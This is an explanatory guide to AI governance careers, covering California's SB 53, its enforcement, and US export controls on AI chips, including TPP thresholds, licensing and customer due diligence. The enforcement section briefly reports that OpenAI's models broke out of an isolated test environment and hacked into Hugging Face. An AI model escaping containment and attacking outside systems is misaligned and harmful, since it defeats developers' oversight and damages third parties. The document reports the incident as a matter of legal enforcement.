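# Careers in AI governance: compute, evaluations and standards, liability, and international coordination

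## What AI governance work is and who does it

AI governance is the work of making and applying the rules, tests, legal duties and agreements that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Governments do a large part of it, alongside courts, standards committees, research institutes and AI companies. Lawyers, economists, analysts, diplomats and civil servants do much of the daily work, and most of them do not train models. The field's main areas are compute governance, evaluations and standards, liability, and international coordination.

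Dafoe (2019) distinguished two senses of "AI governance" in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a talk from Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. The descriptive sense refers to the norms, policies, institutions and laws through which people make and carry out decisions. In the normative sense, the term means a good set of these, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Job titles follow the descriptive sense, so an official who refuses a licence for a shipment of chips is doing AI governance even if the rule behind the refusal turns out to be bad.

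A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the models that meet this description keep changing, lawmakers need a proxy, and a common one is compute, the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *California's SB 53* that later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) counts towards the total. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold; ten thousand of them running continuously would need about four months. Training compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, so an efficiently trained model can fall below the threshold while an outdated one exceeds it.

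### What each area acts on

Compute governance acts on the inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes these as data, algorithms and compute, with human expertise behind all three, and argues that compute is the easiest for a government to control. Big clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count computing operations, and a few firms dominate key steps of production, whereas data and trained models are easy to copy and share. The paper also concedes that a small specialised model might be dangerous without much compute, which is one reason to have the other areas. Evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and technical standards (documents, agreed in a recognised body, on how to build, test or manage something) act on the model and its maker. Liability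 acts on the consequences of harm by settling who pays, though its defenders hope the prospect of paying will change conduct beforehand. International coordination acts on states, each of which can bind only its own companies.

### One policy in six steps

Policies in all of these areas go through roughly the same steps: idea, drafting, adoption, implementation, enforcement and review. California's attempt to regulate frontier models has reached nearly all of them in under three years.

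Ideas usually reach government as memos or reports. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry, while Newsom, in his veto statement, asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities are heading. A working group with members from Stanford, Berkeley, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which emphasized whistleblower protections in its recommendations. People who write such memos and reports have to choose between stretching powers that agencies already have and asking for new laws or institutions. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature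 review from a legal research institute, sorts policy proposals by this distinction.

Drafters turn the idea into specific requirements, in a bill or, at an agency, a draft rule. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out most of what companies had fought in the first: a mandatory shutdown switch, duties that began before training, and annual outside audits. The deadline for reporting a safety incident went from 72 hours to 15 days. The first bill had set penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, while SB 53 capped them at $1 million per violation. For a model that used $100 million of compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Early versions of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes and the Legislature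 decide.

Adoption produces a statute, a published regulation, an agreed standard or a signed agreement. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 1047 had failed at this stage, when he vetoed it after the legislature had passed it.

Implementation produces a wider range of work. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report before they deploy a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office must also set up a channel for the public to report incidents. Private lawyers help companies comply. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance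 Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, explained six duties to companies, including a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models. In export control, implementation typically produces licence decisions, each of which approves or refuses one shipment to one customer.

In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours judged that implementing ideas is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ones. That is plausible, but 80,000 Hours did not measure it, and the nonprofit encourages people to take jobs in AI policy.

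Enforcement work starts with an investigation and may end in a court judgment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and by early October his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices in question (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An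 OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Neither outlet reported a claim under SB 53. The statute probably didn't fit the case, because it penalizes missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, whereas Bonta's complaint is largely about how OpenAI developed and tested its models. This suggests that a lawyer who wants to enforce AI policy in California needs the state's general nuisance and consumer law at least as much as its new AI statute.

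The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in its memo *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In this case, OpenAI announced the July incident itself, and Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because the company has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. One case cannot settle whether the objection is right, but this one looks much more like what the memo predicted than like routine inspection.

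The last stage of the cycle is review, which produces an evaluation report or an amendment. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised information on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees, according to the law firm ZwillGen in *Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2026, before any of these reports were due, OpenAI's Global Affairs team asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Engadget called the request a surprising reversal. Laws on fast-moving problems especially need review. 80,000 Hours noted that Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced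 fentanyl had become the larger threat.

### What each profession does

The same area looks different from different desks. The table gives one typical task for each combination.

| Area | Lawyer | Economist | Analyst | Civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Advises a chip seller on whether a new product needs an export licence | Estimates the sales that domestic chipmakers would lose under a tighter rule | Traces controlled chips through resellers with company and shipping records | Decides a licence application for a data centre abroad |
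| Evaluations and standards | Negotiates the contract that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model | Works out what a testing duty would cost small and large developers | Turns a long test report into a two-page briefing for a minister | Presents the government's comments on a draft standard |
| Liability | Writes the complaint against a developer after an accident | Compares how much developers would spend on precautions under different liability rules | Compiles past incidents so that a committee can see who bore the losses | Drafts an options paper on whether to change the law |
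| International coordination | Words the clause that says when one party may inspect another's site | Models whether a country would gain by breaking a limit on training | Compares two governments' public positions before their experts meet | Writes the negotiating brief and clears it with other ministries |

In practice these categories overlap. Many civil servants trained as lawyers or economists, and "analyst" covers almost anyone who does research, works with numbers and writes for busier people.

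### Who employs them

*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people who want to enter the field, divides institutions by whether they hold formal powers (legal authority over money or rules) or informal ones, such as research, persuasion and setting the agenda. Job-seekers can use this distinction to predict what they would produce day to day.

Legislatures hold the most basic formal powers, which are to pass statutes and set budgets. Stand-alone bills rarely pass in Congress, so legislators often have to attach AI provisions to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence bill. State legislatures tend to move faster but have smaller staffs with less technical knowledge. Ministries, which Americans call departments, prepare policy and carry much of it out. The US Commerce Department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and measurement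 methods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. The State Department handles AI diplomacy.

Regulators, such as BIS, apply rules to particular companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has investigated firms for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. The European Commission's AI Office, in Brussels, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. State attorneys general are also regulators, and their lawyers write policy arguments as well as complaints. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Department of Justice, describes the department's opposition to a federal inquiry into overriding state AI laws and a letter to Congress from a coalition of 36 attorneys general.

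Britain and the United States run well-known testing institutes, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Researchers there test frontier models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, while colleagues without research training arrange access to the models and explain the results to officials. Standards bodies, by contrast, employ small secretariats, and companies, universities or governments employ most of the experts on their committees.

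Courts employ judges and clerks, and law firms argue both sides of cases. Some of this legal work aims to remove rules. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose their training data, arguing that the law is unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

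Think tanks and advocacy groups have no formal power. Their staff write reports, brief officials and testify, and advocacy groups also lobby. In *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours listed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND among the research employers. RAND also works for US agencies under contract. AI companies hire policy staff to respond to bills, lawyers to write the documents the law requires, and researchers to advise on when a model is safe enough to release.

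International organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD have permanent staffs, but people employed elsewhere do much of the international work. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026* for a steering committee whose members, all serving in an individual capacity, came from Tsinghua University, Berkeley, a Singaporean government authority and an industry association. Governments also lend people. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025, updated 2026) named a research director at the national science agency as the country's representative on the expert panel for the *International AI safety report 2026*.

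### Appointees, officials and legislative staff

Inside the US government, people with different job security work on the same policy. Political appointees serve at the president's discretion, and at most until the administration ends. *The US AI policy landscape* counts roughly 4,000 of them across the executive branch, including about 225 in the Executive Office of the President. The most senior need Senate confirmation. Appointees decide the direction of policy, such as whether to tighten chip controls.

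Career officials stay when the administration changes. The law requires agencies to hire and promote them on merit, whatever their politics, although some analysts argue that the Trump administration has introduced some political vetting into hiring. These officials write the details of a rule, read the applications submitted under it, and usually remember what went wrong with the previous version.

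Legislative staff work for Congress, where they write bill text, questions for hearings and letters to agencies, but they don't vote on bills or grant licences. Staff in a member's personal office cover many subjects and also handle constituents' problems. Committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and an election can end them. Other countries divide political and permanent jobs differently. In Britain, permanent civil servants hold almost every post below ministerial level, and only a small group of special advisers arrives and leaves with the ministers.

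### Neighbouring jobs

Employers also advertise "AI governance" jobs that involve managing an organisation's own use of AI. A bank or a hospital may want someone to keep a list of the AI tools its staff use, check suppliers' contracts and decide what data may go into a chatbot. That work protects the organisation and its customers but doesn't change what frontier AI developers do or the rules they work under. The distinction is less clear inside AI companies. A lawyer who drafts a developer's SB 53 framework is doing internal compliance, but the framework is also a public document that the state can hold the company to.

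Technical governance is closer to AI governance. *Technical governance*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, uses the term for work such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities, auditing how companies use compute and assessing whether anyone could enforce a proposed rule. The main prerequisite is a quantitative background, ideally in computer science or machine learning, and most roles also require some programming. According to the guide, many of these jobs demand less technical depth than people assume, and some involve more writing and talking than building. For a threshold such as 10^26 operations, someone with technical training has to estimate how many operations a training run used, and a lawyer has to settle whether fine-tuning counts and what happens to a company that stays just below the threshold.

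## Compute governance: writing the rules on AI chips

American compute policy is mostly about AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, with AMD a distant second, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Officials can therefore regulate most of the supply through a few firms. They can also count chips by model number, and frontier developers need thousands of them.

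Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American export law because American technology went into making it. The chip stays under that law after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

However, a company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power from someone else's data centre, which officials call remote access. BIS took four years to write a rule directly about this. Its main rules on AI chips date from October 2022, October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026. Each was an "interim final rule", which BIS issues as binding law while still asking for comments. To write one, officials choose a threshold, list destinations, settle differences between agencies, estimate costs, publish the text and read the public's comments.

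### Choosing a threshold

A threshold has to separate the chips that the government wants to withhold from the ones it is content to sell. The measure in US rules is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is the basic step of AI arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds normally count both already, so anyone using those figures can skip the doubling. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit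 ones, so its TPP is about the same at either length.

In October 2022 BIS required a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. About a month later Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers called the A800, which was the same processor with the connection slowed to 400. The A800 computed as fast as the A100 but needed no licence, because the rule covered only chips that met both tests. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) had called further significant changes "virtually guaranteed".

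The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its October 2023 revision as a response to comments on part of the first rule. The revision dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with a high score per square millimetre, since a manufacturer could otherwise have sold one large processor as several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence too. Manufacturers can design chips to fall just under a published limit, which is a reason for BIS to keep the power to impose licence requirements by writing to individual companies, as it does in the 2026 rule.

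A chip-industry analyst is most useful at this stage. The analyst lists the products on sale and in development, then works out what a manufacturer could cut from each to get it under the threshold, and how much useful work the modified chip could still do. In 2022, manufacturers could get under the threshold by slowing the connection between chips. A China specialist can say which chips Chinese developers use and for what. An economist estimates the sales on either side of a proposed threshold, and a lawyer writes the definition so that two engineers would calculate the same score for a chip. Congressional aides mostly get involved later, when a redesigned chip makes the news and a committee wants to know how it passed.

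The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP, calculated from a less rounded speed, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. Press reports, such as The Vanguard USA's (2026), round this to about 750. With Nvidia's faster B300, 223 chips are enough. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between two buildings.

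This is a low limit. Even at full speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model, so the rule applies to Chinese customers much smaller than a company training one of the largest models.

### Listing destinations

A list of forbidden countries is easy to avoid, because a Chinese company can have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Since November 2023 the rules have also covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", wherever the company operates. The group is made up of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). A lawyer can write "ultimate parent" into a rule, but a China specialist has to find out who the parent is, often from company filings in Chinese.

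The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Buyers in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and some other allies could receive chips without authorisation, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Many other countries faced a cap, and BIS would normally refuse applications to export to the most sensitive countries. Small orders were exempt up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

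Almost every country outside the top tier had a reason to object to the rule, and so did chipmakers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that chipmakers complained the caps would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, and that the European Commission objected to dozens of countries being given second-tier status. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, a technology trade group complained that officials had rushed the rule without proper consultation. BIS published it days before President Biden left office, with compliance due on 15 May 2025. In the week of that deadline, the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). An economist or a diplomat could have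 predicted most of the objections. It is less clear that better drafting would have saved the rule, since the officials who wrote it were about to leave office.

The Diffusion Rule then stayed on the books for eighteen months and caused problems even though it was unenforced. Morgan Lewis warned in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that nothing would prevent this or a later administration from enforcing it. The rule had also moved part of the headquarters test out of its original section of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS therefore had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad.

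The November 2026 rule finally rescinded it and put a much shorter list in its place. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The four Asian countries had become regular top-ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips after BIS tightened the rules on China. An analyst can see that pattern in trade statistics, but finding out whether the chips were for local use, rental to Chinese companies or resale takes much longer.

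### Settling differences between agencies

BIS sends a draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that circulates it to other departments. Diplomats at the State Department may object on behalf of an ally, and China specialists at the Pentagon may want a lower threshold than economists at Commerce do. BIS's lawyers collect the objections and look for wording that everyone can accept. Congressional aides have no formal role, though a well-timed letter from a committee chair can strengthen one side.

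An agency can withdraw a draft at this stage. A replacement for the Diffusion Rule appeared on the office's website on 26 February 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Medium-sized buyers would have had to accept inspections, and buyers of 200,000 or more would have needed security assurances from their governments and investments in American data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A former official told reporters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

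The November 2026 rule survived, but BIS, the agency that issued it, announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this wording as a sign of the split between agencies. The rule itself went out in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already disagreed in public over restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US suspects of diverting chips to China. Someone who wants to write export rules should probably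 look at jobs in the Treasury and the White House as well as at BIS.

### Estimating the costs

The economist starts with the sales exporters would lose and subtracts the sales they would make to other buyers instead. When chips are scarce, the subtraction is large, because American buyers may be waiting for the chips that Chinese buyers can't get. The government took this into account in a January 2026 rule on licences to export some chips to China. Applicants have to show that the exports won't divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

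The estimate also has to cover how Chinese buyers would respond. When BIS decides whether to keep a control, it asks companies for information about competing foreign products, as PolicyRisk's *Businesses Asked to Submit Foreign-Availability Data* (2026) describes. If a Chinese chip is nearly as good, American companies lose a customer and the control achieves little. The chip-industry analyst estimates how many such chips Chinese factories can make, and the China specialist judges whether Beijing would pay to expand those factories.

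Both sides of the argument over export controls accept this framework but disagree about the numbers. The chip industry holds that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) puts overseas markets at more than 80% of US semiconductor sales. That figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is a poor guide to the cost of restricting AI chips for China. Nvidia's accounts are a better guide. In May 2025, after the licence requirement for the H20, it reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. In the longer term, the industry fears that Chinese customers will turn to Huawei, giving it revenue and a community of developers who write software for its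 chips.

Supporters of controls answer that Huawei can't yet make enough chips to take that business. Kessler told a House hearing in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Meanwhile, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell Chinese-owned companies more than 3.4 million chips of the H200 class, an older but still powerful generation, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them by May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these licence figures, which WFTV reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Licence data is normally confidential, so the release shows what a committee and its aides can add to the debate.

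The applications cover about seventeen times Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and sellers have an incentive to apply for more than they expect to ship. It still suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than domestic ones could replace, which is evidence that the controls limited what they could buy and that American companies lost sales.

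It is harder to show that the controls delayed Chinese AI. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, using outputs from American models. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* cites a report that the model was one of the main reasons for the remote-access rule. If the allegation is true, a leading Chinese developer still preferred American chips and was able to use them despite the controls. That is evidence against the claim that the controls delayed Chinese AI, and also against the claim that they led Chinese developers to switch to Chinese chips.

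American policy has not settled on either theory. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese-owned companies together have at least 1,160 times the computing power at which remote access now requires a licence. Approvals are not completed sales, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Even so, it is hard to justify both the approvals and the licence threshold with the same estimate of the danger. The controls have probably kept many chips from Chinese buyers so far. Whether they will look wise in 2030 depends mostly on how fast Huawei would have grown without them, which no one can observe.

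### Publishing the rule and finding the authority for it

BIS posted the 132-page remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Before a rule is published, lawyers have to write the detailed provisions that rarely make the news. This one gives shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, and specifies what sellers must find out about a data centre's customers.

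The hardest legal problem was whether BIS could regulate remote access. Its power is over exports, and it had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Congress could have settled the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of use. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and BIS had supported it, but it has not become law. The congressional aides who draft such a bill and find its co-sponsors also have to win support for it in the Senate.

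The rule works without the statute by regulating the chip. An exporter needs the licence because of where the hardware is going and whom it will serve. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which requires its own permission.

BIS also argues that part of the ban had existed since 2023. That year's rule covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads "for" to include exports to a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review treat this reading as a trick. WilmerHale is more restrained but finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. Months earlier, a Baker McKenzie attorney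 had said it was "widely acknowledged" that the department couldn't enforce a regulation on remote access. A court may eventually have to decide, and the lawyers who drafted the new rule presumably wrote parts of it in anticipation of a legal challenge.

### Writing a useful comment

Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Comments on these rules have had some effect before. The October 2023 revision addressed criticisms of the first rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its procedures for chip factories in January 2025 "in response to requests from the public", according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Most commenters are companies and trade associations with lawyers on staff, but an outsider with a specific point can be just as useful to the official revising the text.

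Public comments have a simple format. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) opens with the rule's title, citation, docket number and regulatory identification number, which for the remote-access rule is 0694-AK50. A good comment then focuses on one provision, gives evidence of the problems it will cause, and offers replacement wording. Drafters can't use general support or opposition to revise the rule. Comments normally become public, so they should not include trade secrets.

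Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days if they supply a "significant" volume of computing power, but the rule doesn't define "significant". A&O Shearman suggests it may mean more than 12,000,000 TPP. A commenter could ask BIS to put that number in the text, and could supply a table showing how many of each common chip it equals, since BIS didn't publish one.

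A technically minded commenter might point out that the limit ignores how long the chips are rented. TPP measures speed, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a single day appears to exceed the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting more than 300 times as much computation. An economist could estimate how many short rentals the rule would catch, and a lawyer could draft a minimum duration. The chip-industry analyst would then have to check whether a customer could get around the rule by renting 10,000 chips for slightly less than the minimum.

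## Compute governance: licences, customer checks and enforcement

Once a rule on AI chips is in force, companies and officials have to apply it sale by sale. In a hypothetical sale, a data centre operator in Osaka orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a manufacturer in California. The operator plans to rent all of them to Lantern Bay, a start-up in Singapore. A technology group in Hangzhou, China, owns Lantern Bay through a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

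### Classifying the goods

The manufacturer's export compliance lawyer starts by finding the entry on the US control list that covers the servers. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The code depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), so the lawyer needs figures from an engineer. The lawyer also has to decide whether US export law covers the goods. It covers servers shipped from California, but companies that assemble machines in several countries can get this badly wrong.

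In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over alleged illegal exports to SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. In 2020 the US government had put SMIC on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Applied Materials kept selling SMIC ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, but first sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for more assembly and testing. Its trade team had concluded that a machine became foreign-made if the work abroad "substantially transformed" it and two other tests didn't apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that substantial transformation is a customs concept that "does not appear anywhere in the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, according to Mondaq (2026). BIS alleged 54 illegal shipments from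 Korea to China between March 2021 and June 2022.

Customs lawyers use the trade team's test to decide which country a product comes from for tariffs, and someone who moves from customs law to export controls could easily carry it over. Still, the sums at stake justified asking BIS first. BIS set the penalty at the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments, and required two annual audits. It also reported that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer worked at the company. Because Applied Materials settled, no court has ruled on whether BIS read the regulations correctly.

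In January 2026, Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai branch had supplied SMIC's Beijing factory, paid a $1.5 million penalty after reporting itself. The maximum was more than $5 million, so an export lawyer who persuades a client to disclose a mistake early can save the client several million dollars.

### Checking the customer

Exporters don't need a licence just because advanced chips are going to Japan, so whether the Osaka sale needs one depends on who will use the servers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule covers renting as well as buying, so the California manufacturer has to obtain and keep records of how the Osaka operator checks its customers, including whether anyone from China or another restricted country indirectly owns or controls them.

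Someone at the Osaka operator therefore has to trace Lantern Bay's owners. Singapore's company register shows a Cayman shareholder, and the Cayman Islands don't publish who owns it. The operator asks Lantern Bay for an ownership chart, then checks it against the Hangzhou group's filings in China, the directors' other jobs and the bank account that will pay the bills. The chart leads to an owner in Hangzhou. The 800 chips add up to about 12.7 million TPP, above the rule's limit of 12 million for companies from restricted countries, so the manufacturer needs a licence.

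Even if Lantern Bay had no Chinese owner, the operator would have to ask Lantern Bay whom it was working for. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. If the data centre won't hand over the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so refusing doesn't protect the manufacturer. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises companies to keep their records for at least five years.

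Compliance staff also have to check whether an order makes sense. In what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro conspired to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The ostensible buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers needed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

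An analyst could have made that estimate in a few minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, which at 10 kilowatts each would draw 89 megawatts before cooling. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, and that start-ups use servers as assets to raise money for data centre space. That may be true of some buyers, but a seller can hold back delivery until the buyer produces a lease and a power contract.

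### Applying for the licence

The manufacturer's counsel applies to BIS for a licence and submits the purchase order, the ownership chart and a description of what Lantern Bay will do with the chips. A licensing officer, often someone with an engineering background, reads the application and sends it to the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Intelligence analysts check the names against classified reports, perhaps to see whether the Hangzhou group also works for the Chinese military. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official decides, and the losing side can appeal to more senior officials.

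This review works only if the other departments have the same information as BIS. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, recommended that BIS give them access to all relevant information and consult them before changing the conditions on a licence. The Commerce Department agreed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The average took 62 days, up from 60 in 2024, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. A bill introduced in Congress put the number of applications for 2024 at more than 45,000. If both counts use the same definition, BIS processed about a third fewer applications in 2025 and took slightly longer on average. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) names staff turnover as another cause of the slowdown.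 The averages cover every kind of goods, so a chip exporter can't use them to predict how long its own application will take.

Before deciding on a licence application, BIS can send someone to see whether the customer is real. It made 54 of these pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 560 applications. For nearly all the other applications, officials relied on documents, databases and intelligence.

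### Conditions and delivery

Suppose the departments approve the Osaka sale on condition that Lantern Bay uses no more than 200 of the chips, that every server stays at the site and that the operator reports its customers each quarter. Someone at the operator has to keep meeting these conditions long after the lawyers have finished work on the sale. One of the camera maker Teledyne FLIR's licences, for example, required a record of the date, customer and serial number for each product demonstration in China. BIS alleged that an affiliate hadn't kept these records, and this was one of several charges that the company settled for $1 million in February 2026, Mondaq reports.

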